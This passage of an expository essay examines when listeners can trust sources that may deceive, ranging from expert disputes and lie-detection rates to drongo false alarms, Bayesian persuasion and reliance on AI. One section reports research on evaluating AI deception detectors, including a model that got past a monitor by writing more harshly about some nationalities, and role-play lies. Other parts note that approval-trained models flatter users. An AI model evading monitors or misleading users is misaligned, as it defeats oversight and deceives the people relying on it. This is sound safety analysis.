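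An investor still has to act, even without knowledge. In the earlier example, following a "good" rating made sense only if at least a third of analysts were honest. Whether it makes sense to trust by default therefore depends on how common strategic speakers are and how much harm an error would do.

### Five kinds of evidence, and how to counterfeit them

A default right to believe does not help when two experts contradict each other. Goldman asks what evidence a novice could use to choose between them without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

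A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But the novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He has less confidence in how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, because coaching can produce both qualities. Guerrero thinks coaching undermines the whole approach. On his view, a coach can train a speaker to reply confidently to every objection, and a novice who cannot follow the content will not notice that the replies are empty.

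Agreement from other experts is evidence for a source's claims only if those experts formed their views at least partly independently, so a source can fake this support by recruiting followers. Credentials can also be unreliable. Guerrero describes sham institutions that award qualifications, rating bodies that call everyone excellent, and industries that set up their own "peer-reviewed" journals. A genuine expert can also mislead by presenting a qualification in one field as if it covered a neighbouring one.

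Evidence about interests is often easier for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug company sponsors. The gap gives a reader a reason to discount a favourable conclusion from a company-funded study. It does not prove that the companies' researchers distorted their findings, because companies may fund studies only of their more promising drugs. A strategic source can avoid this discount by hiding who pays it. And if every expert in a field has the same interest, comparing their interests does not help the novice choose between them.

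Goldman considers track records potentially the best evidence. Only an expert can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can see whether it happens. Likewise, a car owner with no mechanical knowledge can tell whether a repair worked. A correct answer is unlikely to be a lucky guess when thousands of answers were possible. Experts who have proved themselves this way can train and vouch for others, so the novice does not have to test everyone. But a strategic source can build a misleadingly good record by publicizing only its successes or, as discussed earlier, by being honest until the stakes are high enough.

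Guerrero distinguishes whether someone is an expert from whether they are saying what they believe. Good arguments, credentials and correct answers are mainly evidence of expertise, so they do less to help a listener who is worried about deception. Proof of expertise also confirms that the source knows more than the listener.

Drawing on Elizabeth Anderson's work, Guerrero also suggests looking for a record of integrity. Warning signs include faking data, quoting opponents out of context, refusing to share methods, repeating refuted claims without answering the refutation, and selling testimony that conflicts with what the expert has said elsewhere. Outsiders can understand many of these signs but may have trouble finding them, so a clean record is weak evidence of integrity if nobody has investigated it.

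A source's sincerity is easier to judge when listeners can see that the source would suffer if its claim were false. Guerrero recalls that Chinese airline officials responsible for protecting their computers from the "millennium bug" were on a plane as the year 2000 began. An official who knew that the systems were unsafe would have been much less willing to fly. The flight was therefore good evidence that the officials believed the systems were safe, though officials who were honestly mistaken would have boarded too.

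*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute by assessing the issue themselves, but it also challenges Goldman's alternative of assessing the experts' reliability.

### Cognitive islands

Goldman's solution works best in fields where outsiders can eventually see the results. Nguyen calls these fields "obvious" in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. Anyone can test a supposed axe-throwing expert by giving them an axe and a target. Most people cannot assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they know that planes rarely crash, which gives them some reason to trust the profession and the licences it awards.

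In a "subtle" field, only experts can tell good work from bad. To most people, a proof in number theory looks no different from nonsense. A subtle field may still have links to an obvious one. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. A subtle field with no such links is a cognitive island, where listeners would need the expertise they lack to recognize an expert. Nguyen's most plausible examples are morality and art. He also suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash came close, because outsiders found its tests obscure and difficult to apply.

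Nguyen argues, contrary to some philosophers, that expert advice can be useful on an island, because people with some ability in the field can use that ability to find others who are better. But their own errors influence whom they choose, and the advice may then reinforce those errors. He calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor malicious.

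Suppose a listener chooses between advisers by how often they agree with the listener's own answers to yes-or-no questions. A good adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 30 per cent, and everyone's errors are independent. A listener who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with the good adviser on 66 per cent of questions and with the bad one on 42 per cent, and so will choose the good one. If the listener is right only 40 per cent of the time, those figures become 42 and 54 per cent, and the listener will choose the bad adviser.

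A strategic adviser who knows the listener's opinions can get the highest score by agreeing with all of them. Even the more capable listener would prefer this flatterer, who scores 100 per cent, to the good adviser, who scores 66 per cent. On an island, the listener would have no outside result to reveal the mistake.

### Are people gullible?

Psychologists disagree about how readily people believe what they hear. Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed in 2010 that humans have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which check a message for reasons to doubt it while the listener is still working out what it means. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) summarises this theory and lists what the mechanisms monitor, including the speaker's competence, goodwill and past reliability, signs of hesitation, and whether the message fits what the listener already knows. Hugo Mercier argues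 from the history of propaganda and advertising that people are not gullible. Most attempts at mass persuasion fail, and people are especially sceptical of claims that contradict their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources.

According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people usually presume honesty without considering the alternative. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. The presumption is usually correct because most of what people say is honest, but it leaves them vulnerable to the occasional liar.

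The two theories are closer than they seem. Maynard points out that being vigilant means looking for reasons to doubt a message, not reasons to trust it, so people provisionally accept a message that raises no doubts. The theories differ mainly on how much people check a message before accepting it. Both theories imply that a deceiver should avoid raising suspicion, for example by making claims that fit what the listener already believes.

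Mercier's evidence shows that people often resist persuasion, but not that they can recognize lies. Someone who rejects every surprising claim avoids many lies but also rejects many claims that are true. Suspicious people also sometimes adjust too little for possible deception, as receivers did in Cai and Wang's experiments.

### How well people spot lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies.

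These figures come mostly from experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses them in light of truth-default theory and considers what the even split implies. If lies are much rarer outside the laboratory, an accusation of lying is much less likely to be correct there.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages, or 5 per cent, are lies. The average judge correctly identifies about 24 of them, but also wrongly calls 39 per cent of the 950 true messages lies, or about 371. Only 24 of the judge's 395 accusations are correct, or about 6 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of lies.

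| Messages that are lies | "Lie" verdicts that are right | "Truth" verdicts that are right | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of believing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| 20% | 23% | 82% | 58% | 80% |
| 5% | 6% | 96% | 60% | 95% |
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 61% | 99% |

If lies are rare, a listener who believes everything makes far fewer mistakes than the average person trying to detect lies. This supports Levine's view that trusting by default is sensible. But such a listener never catches a lie, so believing everything may be a poor policy if one undetected lie would do great harm.

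The calculation assumes that people outside the laboratory accuse others of lying as readily as judges asked to look for lies in an experiment. They probably accuse less often, which would mean fewer false accusations but more undetected lies.

The judge's verdict provides very little evidence. By Bayes's rule, a "lie" verdict multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. Learning that a speaker belongs to a group that lies 20 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent multiplies the odds by 4.75. If motive makes that much difference to how often people lie, a listener learns much more from knowing what a speaker stands to gain than from watching the speaker's face.

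A weak suspicion can help a listener decide what to check. In the earlier inspection game, checking was worthwhile once the probability of a lie exceeded 5 per cent, so a verdict that raised it from 5 to 6 per cent would justify a check, but not an accusation.

Researchers have debated why people detect lies so poorly. One explanation is that listeners watch for the wrong signs. Levine (2018) notes, for example, that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. Another explanation is that lying produces few reliable signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations in four meta-analyses and concluded that the weakness of the signs was the main problem. If so, teaching people to look for different signs would not help much. The paper also found a strong correlation (0.59) between appearing incompetent and being judged deceptive, which puts a nervous honest speaker at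 a disadvantage against a polished liar.

Some people may be better at detecting lies than others. "Lie defectives", in *Science News*, reports that Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman found small groups of psychotherapists and police officers who were good at spotting the kinds of lies they encountered at work. Bond and DePaulo dispute that individuals differ so much, and used a statistical method that corrects for chance variation in short tests. When lies are rare, even a skilled judge's accusations might be mostly wrong. If 5 per cent of messages are lies, someone who correctly classifies 80 per cent of both lies and truths will be right in only 17 per cent of accusations.

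Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch a lie by watching the liar. In 2002, Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked people to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had found out later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. The study could not include undiscovered lies, but it suggests that listeners usually learn the truth too late for it to affect their original decision.

### When fluency costs nothing

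Maynard suggests that AI systems based on language models may get past human vigilance even when they are not trying to deceive. This hypothesis has not been tested directly. It starts from the observation that people treat fluency, warmth and attention to their particular problem as signs of a good source. A person usually has to understand a complicated subject to explain it fluently, and has to spend time to be helpful. A language model produces the same qualities easily, whether its answer is true or false.

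Maynard calls an AI system's fluency and responsiveness "honest non-signals". The system really has these qualities, but its fluency does not indicate understanding as a person's would. People have learned to discount an advertiser's boasts because they know that boasts are easy to make and that the advertiser wants their money. An AI system has no obvious motive of this kind, though the company that runs it may. Users may also ask the system whether an argument is sound or a source is reliable, and so rely on it for the judgement that would have protected them.

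Other research supports some of this. Maynard cites experiments in which people found fluent statements more believable even when they knew better, and evidence that training on human approval leads models to agree with users. A large experiment on AI persuasion found changes in attitudes, but Maynard acknowledges that it measured short-term effects and did not test whether vigilance had failed.

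Maynard expects the effect to be weaker when users have been warned, know the subject, compare several sources, face an important decision or get clear feedback about errors. People might also learn to discount fluent AI answers, as they learned to discount advertising. He also suggests, though he calls this speculation, that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable because they use AI more and trust their own ability to spot problems. Experience could equally make them more careful.

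### Testing a deception detector

Because people are poor at telling when a speaker is lying, researchers have tried to build detectors for AI systems that do not rely on the system's manner. A common kind, called a probe, reads the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer and classifies the answer as honest or deceptive. With these detectors too, a larger share of alarms are false when lies are rarer. If 5 per cent of answers were lies, a probe that caught 95 per cent of lies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest answers would be right in half of its alarms. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, the same probe would be right in about 2 per cent of them.

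A developer needs to know a detector's error rates accurately before relying on it. The rate of false alarms is easier to measure, given plenty of answers known to be honest. Measuring the miss rate, the share of deceptions the detector fails to catch, requires many confirmed cases of deception. A detector that caught all of 20 confirmed cases could still have a true miss rate as high as 14 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent confidence limit.

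In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the confirmed cases they need to evaluate such a detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

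Some apparent deception may be closer to a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have no aim regarding Alice's beliefs. In a harder case, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might have picked up a habit of writing about some nationalities in harsher terms. Smith and colleagues think the habit more likely but would want further investigation. One test is to change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

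Role-play also makes it harder to judge whether a model is being deceptive. In one example from MASK, a test of honesty in AI models, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often answered that it was an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. If the model treated the scene as fiction, it was not trying to deceive anyone.

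A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think Gemini may have adopted the belief, in which case its false answers about its identity would not have been lies.

Mislabelled examples can make a useless detector look good. If 80 of 100 answers labelled deceptive are really role-play, a detector that recognizes only role-play will score 80 per cent on them without catching any deception.

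Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning includes a plan to deceive, a researcher can confidently label the answer as deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models, whose most sophisticated known deception still relies on written reasoning. But a test set built this way contains only deception that the model put into words. A detector could pass by recognizing those words, so passing would not show whether it could catch a model that kept its plan out of the text.

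Researchers can also train a model to hold a particular belief and then to lie about it, but once the model has learned to hide the belief, it is difficult to confirm that the model acquired it. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model that has learned to believe that the user is a woman might refuse to say so but still adjust its advice. Systems that also take actions may provide similar evidence, because their actions can contradict their answers.

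Another option is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Smith and colleagues suggest that this would catch all strategic deception and much else, and that examples would be easier to produce. That seems too optimistic, because a source can also deceive with true statements, as when a car seller mentions the good engine but not the worn brakes. Follow-up questions might force such a source to lie or admit what it left out, but only if the listener knows what to ask.

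Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a detector trained on simple or staged lies also works on strategic deception, though they do not rule out that it might. A developer would want evidence that the detector works on such deception before taking a step as costly as pausing a system's deployment in response to the detector's alarm.

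## Dependence: what a source without a substitute can get away with

A listener who can neither check a claim nor judge the speaker's honesty can still ignore the source. How well this works depends on what the listener would act on instead. A driver who knows a fair amount about engines can ignore a mechanic who sometimes lies, but one who would otherwise be guessing may do better to keep listening, even after discovering some of the lies.

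### The tolerance threshold

Suppose two states are equally likely and the source knows which one holds. Whichever it is, the source tells the truth with probability h and otherwise names the other state. The listener also has an alternative, such as their own judgement or a simple test, which is right with probability r. The listener has to choose between the two only when they conflict, and then exactly one of them is right.

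Let h be 0.9 and r be 0.8, with unrelated errors. In 1,000 decisions, only the source is right 180 times and only the alternative is right 80 times. A listener who sides with the source in every conflict is therefore right in 180 conflicts out of 260, or 69 per cent. More generally,

P(only the source is right) − P(only the alternative is right) = h − r,

because the cases in which both are right count equally towards h and r. The listener should side with the source only if h is greater than r. Since the source lies with probability 1 − h, the listener tolerates a lie rate of up to 1 − r. That is 5 per cent if the alternative is right 95 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent if it is right 60 per cent of the time.

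An honest source would raise the listener's accuracy from r to 1. If the source lies as often as the listener will tolerate, accuracy stays at r, the same as without the source. The sources that could help a listener most can therefore also lie most often.

The rule holds even if the errors are related, but it assumes that the listener knows h and r. A listener who underrates their own judgement will tolerate too much lying. The rule also assumes that the source always knows the state. If the source's belief is right only with probability k, the listener tolerates a lie rate of up to (k − r)/(2k − 1). The source's room to lie therefore comes from the gap between what it knows and what the listener could find out without it. For k = 0.95, the limit is 39 per cent when r is 0.6, but zero when r is also 0.95.

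The calculation is different for a source that lies in only one of the two states, like the biased analysts discussed earlier. If its errors are unrelated to the alternative's, the listener follows it as long as it lies in no more than (1 − r)/r of the bad states, which is about 5 per cent when r is 0.95 and 67 per cent when r is 0.6. A source that can see what the alternative shows can choose to lie only when the alternative is also wrong, so its lies never produce a conflict that might make the listener suspicious.

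### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far both kinds of mistake have cost the same. Now let the source warn of danger while the alternative suggests that all is well. Ignoring a true warning costs M, and heeding a false one costs F. If the errors are unrelated, the listener should heed the warning when

h/(1 − h) > (F/M) × r/(1 − r).

When r is 0.95 and ignoring a true warning does as much harm as heeding a false one, this again limits the lie rate to 5 per cent. If ignoring a true warning does ten times as much harm, the limit for false warnings rises to about 34 per cent. The limit for false reassurance falls to about 0.5 per cent, because the listener needs very strong evidence to relax when the alternative suggests danger. A deceiver can therefore cause such a listener needless alarm much more easily than it can hide a real threat.

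Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, reach a related result about animals that flee when they hear another species' alarm. In their model, natural selection favours listening most when the listener faces serious threats and is poor at spotting predators itself. The most useful calls come from a caller as vulnerable as the listener, even if other callers are more accurate. Such a caller raises many false alarms in order to miss few predators, and the listener benefits from the same trade-off. If predators are extremely common, however, selection may favour ignoring some alarms, because an animal that fled from every one would have no time to eat.

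The callers in that model make honest mistakes. But a listener deciding whether to flee cares how often alarms are false, whatever the reason, so a deceiver can exploit the same tolerance.

### Drongos and their false alarms

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, does this. Drongos perch above other animals while they forage, and call when they see a predator. They follow meerkats and other animals, including pied babblers, birds that dig in the sand for insects and see little while digging.

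In *Singing for Your Supper*, Radford, Bell and colleagues compared babblers' behaviour in the two minutes before and after a drongo began keeping watch. In 116 comparisons, the babblers looked up less often, caught more food, spread out more widely and ventured further into the open once the drongo was there. Recordings of a drongo's watch calls had similar effects on eight groups, but these were generally weaker than the effects of a babbler's watch calls. A babbler on watch is thus a better source for its group, but it cannot look for food in the meantime.

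Drongos also call when there is no predator. If an animal has found a large piece of food, a false alarm may make it run for cover, and the drongo can then take the food it leaves behind. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower et al., 2014) reports 688 attempted thefts by 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert over 847.5 hours of observation. Theft supplied 23 per cent of the drongos' food by weight. According to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*, Flower's earlier study of 50 drongos found that about half of their thefts involved a false alarm.

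Even if three alarms in four were false, the victims would still benefit from fleeing as long as ignoring a real predator did them more harm than losing three meals. Since a predator may kill them, they could reasonably tolerate a much higher share of false alarms.

Babblers behave in a less calculating way. In one of Flower's experiments, 22 babblers with food heard three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart. When all three calls were of the same type, the babblers returned to their food sooner after the third. When the third call was of a different type, they stayed away from the food for as long as before. They seem to have lost interest in the repeated call without learning to distrust alarms in general.

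Each drongo has between 9 and 32 calls to switch to. Of the 51 types that researchers had recorded in false alarms, 45 imitated other species. In a separate test on 20 babblers, imitated alarms kept the birds from their food for longer than the drongo's own alarms did. It made no difference whether the drongo was imitating a babbler or a starling.

Flower and his colleagues also observed 151 occasions on which a drongo tried to rob the same target again. The drongo changed its call 74 per cent of the time, and was more likely to do so if the last attempt had failed. After a failure, a new call succeeded more often than the old one. The evidence for these last two findings is fairly weak (p = 0.039 and p = 0.045), but they fit the much clearer playback results. A simple habit of changing any call that fails would produce the same pattern, so these results don't show that drongos understand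 what their victims believe.

Flower suggests two limits on this strategy. Victims might eventually get used to a drongo's whole repertoire, and animals that can recognize individuals might judge a warning by who gives it. Siberian jays appear to do this. Neighbours who intrude on a jay's territory sometimes give false warnings to get at food. In playback experiments in *Who do you trust* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021), breeding jays fled sooner and returned later after warnings from former group members than after those from neighbours or strangers.

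### More lies, and more at stake

Having no substitute for a source can harm a listener, who will tolerate more lies and, separately, may stake more on each message.

Suppose two clients each have an adviser who lies as often as possible while still being right as often as the client's best alternative source. The first client's alternative is right 95 per cent of the time, so the adviser can lie 5 per cent of the time. The second client's is right 60 per cent of the time, so the adviser can lie 40 per cent of the time. If each client stakes $1,000 per decision and loses it whenever the adviser lies, the lies cost the first client an average of $50 per decision and the second $400. If the second client trusts the adviser's special knowledge and stakes $5,000 per decision instead, the average loss rises to $2,000, even though the adviser lies no more often.

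Someone who would have been wrong 40 per cent of the time without the source loses less by believing a lie than someone who would almost always have been right. Dependence still raises the stakes, because people with a good source attempt things they would otherwise avoid. Babblers go further into the open when a drongo is on watch, and a patient agrees to an operation only because a surgeon recommends it. If the source can recognize these occasions, it has most reason to save its lies for them.

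The two effects require different responses. A listener who learns more about the subject has to tolerate fewer lies, but one who can't learn more may still be able to risk less on what the source says.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses an example to show how much a source can gain when the listener has nobody else to ask. The source in the example never makes a false statement.

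A judge must convict or acquit each defendant and wants only to reach the right verdict. She knows that 30 defendants in 100 are guilty. With no evidence, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. He decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and whom to question, but the law requires him to report the full result.

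A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. Like the company that used a lenient product test in the previous example, the prosecutor gets more convictions with a less accurate investigation, one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then leaves the judge 50 per cent sure of guilt, and in the model, she convicts at that probability. (If she needed to be more than 50 per cent sure, the prosecutor could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people.) She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

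The judge still reaches only 70 correct verdicts (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), so like the regulator in that example, she gains nothing from the evidence. Without it, she would be right 70 per cent of the time, so she tolerates errors in 30 per cent of cases, and the prosecutor uses all of them to convict innocent people.

If the judge can rely on either the prosecutor or an independent investigator who is right 80 per cent of the time, but not both, the prosecutor has to match that accuracy. He can then secure at most 20 wrongful convictions and 50 convictions in all. If the investigator is right 95 per cent of the time, those limits fall to 5 and 35.

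The result depends heavily on commitment. The prosecutor chooses the investigation before knowing how it will turn out, the judge knows which one he chose, and the prosecutor cannot distort the result. If he could say "guilty" whenever he liked, he would say it about everyone and the judge would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the assumption is weaker than it looks. The prosecutor may conceal results, provided that the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he reports. They compare this with clinical trials, whose designs researchers must register in advance, and with companies that let customers try a product. They also prove that a source that cannot commit in this way never gains more than one that can, so 60 convictions is an upper limit.

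*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers commitment that may fail. In its example, a central bank either publishes its official report or, with some probability, releases whatever message the country's leader wants, and a firm deciding how much to invest can't tell which has happened. To apply this idea to the prosecutor, suppose the laboratory reports its result honestly with probability x and otherwise says "guilty" regardless. Interference then incriminates 70(1 − x) innocent people in every 100 defendants, and the judge will accept no more than 30. If x is at least 4/7, the prosecutor can still get 60 convictions by making the official test stricter to compensate. If x is lower, he gets none, because even a perfect test can't make up for the interference.

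The judge in the original example considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad. In the economist Matthew Robertson's version, she considers wrongful convictions worse. If she considers them nine times as bad, she will convict only when she is at least 90 per cent sure of guilt. The prosecutor can then win 33 convictions, only about three of them of innocent people. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still gains from persuasion even if the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, but only if he does not underestimate her aversion. For example, an investigation that leaves this judge only 50 per cent sure would produce no convictions.

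### Why people depend on experts anyway

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence* that people cannot avoid relying on experts, and that doing so is rational. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the evidence, but in Hardwig's view their belief can be rational if they have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for it. A layperson who tried to work everything out alone would end up with worse-supported beliefs. Experts also rely on other experts, both outside their own specialities and within them. Hardwig cites a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

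This amounts to saying that h is greater than r on most technical questions, which is surely right. But h can be greater than r even when the source lies regularly. The judge who convicts 60 people responds rationally to the evidence, yet half of them are innocent. Hardwig's argument gives laypeople a reason to follow experts but no assurance that the experts are honest.

The economist Roger Koppl pays more attention to how experts come to have no substitutes. In his 2018 book *Expert Failure*, he defines an expert as someone paid for an opinion. He argues that experts are most likely to fail when they face no competition and decide for other people instead of just advising them. Forensic science is one of his main cases. Often a single laboratory examines the evidence for the police, and jurors have no practical way to repeat its work. Even honest analysts may read an ambiguous fingerprint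 differently if they work closely with the police and know whom the police suspect.

Hardwig and Koppl differ on how far dependence is inevitable. Jurors judge fingerprints poorly because the subject is difficult, and no reform will change that. But whoever runs the justice system decides whether jurors get a second laboratory's report, and could provide one by adding rival laboratories. A listener whose source has no substitute should ask whether this is because the subject is difficult or because somebody benefits from keeping alternatives away.

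### Deferring to AI systems that outperform experts

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) asks how people should treat an AI system that is more accurate than human experts in some field. Preemptionism is the view that they should replace their own reasons with the system's verdict rather than combine the two. The argument for this view is based on the system's track record. Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time and its user 70 per cent, with unrelated errors. A user who always follows the system is right 95 per cent of the time, while one who sides with it in only half of their disagreements is right 82.5 per cent of the time.

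Lange argues that preemptionism, the view that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons, does not hold for AI systems. A system's output may not reflect everything the user knows, but the system's record of success encourages users to assume that it does. Many systems give no reasons that a user could examine, and they do not show the hesitation that might reveal a human expert's doubts. A doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without weighing other evidence may have no grounds for believing it except the system's authority.

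He proposes that users treat the verdict as strong evidence and add it to their own. In his account, the user defers by default but should withhold or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which researchers have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees.
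- The user has relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

In the figures above, the user and the system disagree in 32 per cent of cases, and those cases contain 70 per cent of the system's errors. The system is still right 89 per cent of the time in those cases, so a user with nothing else to go on should follow it. But a user who can check some answers more closely benefits from having kept their own reasons, because disagreement shows which answers to check. The track-record argument therefore supports accepting most of the system's verdicts, but it gives users little reason to stop forming their own views.

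A track record is also an average, so it can hide poor accuracy on some questions. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time overall could be right 99 per cent of the time on 19 questions in 20 and only 19 per cent of the time on the rest. If it benefits from misleading people on those remaining questions, its overall accuracy is the wrong number to compare with the user's. In setting out the case for preemptionism, Lange mentions that AI systems face no social or economic pressure and so may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts. This seems too generous, since training a system on people's approval can give it an incentive to mislead them.

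In *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, Ryder (2026) defines a model as committing "epistemic betrayal" if people depend on it for knowledge and it selects and manages misleading outputs when more transparent ones were available. Like Sobel's definition of deception, this compares what the source said with what it could have said, and requires no claim about the source's intentions. The dependence condition is a reasonable way to decide which cases matter most, though a listener with a good alternative can also be deceived.

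Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) take a more practical approach in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They start from Hardwig's point that nobody can master every subject, and ask what would justify trust in AI systems that gather and produce knowledge. Their answer includes demonstrated competence, claims that others could disprove if they were false, and technical records of where information came from. These measures would help people estimate h in the threshold, and would make a low h harder to hide.

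People's trust does not always follow such evidence. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid course, and in some of those an AI assistant caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. The mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to use the adviser again, but seeing the AI assistant correct it did not raise their trust in the assistant. This was a single interaction with modest stakes, so it may be weak evidence about long-term reliance, but it suggests that dependent people judge the person they deal with and think less about which part of the process produced the right answer.

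### When reliance wears away the alternative

The calculations so far treat r as fixed. But if the listener's alternative to the source is their own skill, relying on the source may reduce that skill. Lange calls this expertise atrophy, and Marchal and colleagues list "cognitive deskilling" among the risks of badly designed AI systems.

Suppose a listener starts out right 90 per cent of the time without the source and loses five percentage points for every year without practice. At the start, the listener will tolerate a lie rate of up to 10 per cent. After six years, the limit is 40 per cent. A source that lied 15 per cent of the time from the start would lose this listener, but it can keep them if it first stays honest for a little over a year. The listener makes no obvious mistake, because following the source is the more accurate choice every year. The source appears to become more valuable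 without improving, because the gap between its accuracy and the listener's keeps growing.

The best-known evidence that this can happen to experts comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they performed without the system. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

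Critics pointed out that the study was observational, so something other than the AI system may have caused the decline. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived, and suggested that doctors may have been more tired. Even when the doctors used the system, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also below the original rate. Loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain that, so the workload or the mix of patients may have changed as well. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill.

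The study therefore suggests that r can fall, though it is fairly weak evidence of how fast. Nobody claims that the system misled the doctors, so the study is not evidence of deception. But if the decline was real, the doctors became less able to notice whether the system was misleading them.

### Keeping a way out

The most direct defence is to keep practising without the source. If a source is right 97 per cent of the time and a listener 90 per cent, making one decision in ten without the source lowers the listener's overall accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. This small loss keeps the tolerated lie rate at 10 per cent instead of letting it drift towards 40. Listeners can also write down their own answer before looking at the source's, which takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy, and shows them where the two disagree. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries" designed to protect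 human resilience.

It is unclear how much practice is enough. After the AI system arrived, the doctors in the Polish study still performed nearly half of their examinations without it. If the system did cause their performance to decline, occasional practice may offer little protection, and practice without feedback might not help at all.

A listener who cannot maintain the skill can limit how much depends on any one message. An investor who caps the amount put into each recommendation limits the damage from a lie without having to identify it. The cap also reduces the gain from good advice, and this approach is impossible for decisions that can't be divided, such as whether to have an operation.

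The listener can also refuse to follow a source that is only slightly better than nothing. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example gains nothing from the prosecutor because she will convict at 50 per cent certainty, and he provides only enough evidence to reach it. If she could commit to convicting only at 90 per cent, he would offer better evidence, because he prefers 33 convictions in 100 cases to none. She would then reach the right verdict in about 97 cases in 100 instead of 70, which is an improvement even if she considers wrongful convictions no worse than wrongful acquittals.

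The commitment is hard to keep, as it is for a regulator who gives no credit for ambiguous tests. A listener whose own judgement is right 60 per cent of the time, and who drops a source that is right 80 per cent of the time, will make twice as many mistakes until the source improves or another one turns up. Accepting those mistakes can be worthwhile if the source needs the listener enough to change its behaviour, but a source with plenty of other listeners may let this one go.

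## Several sources: when rivals expose a deceiver and when they do not

A listener can often stop depending on a source by finding a second one reliable enough to switch to. The second source may also know enough to expose the first one's lies, which leaves fewer claims that the listener cannot check. Whether it exposes them depends on its goals, what it can prove and where it got its information.

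### When facts can be proved

The used cars in the section on checking are worth between $1,000 and $5,000, and a credulous buyer assumes that a car without a mechanic's report is worth $3,000. The owner shows reports of $4,000 and $5,000 and hides reports of $1,000 and $2,000. If a rival dealer who wants the buyer to walk away also has the report, the dealer shows it whenever the car is worth less than $3,000. A car for which nobody shows a report is then worth exactly the $3,000 that the buyer assumed, so the buyer learns the value of every car without thinking about anyone's motives.

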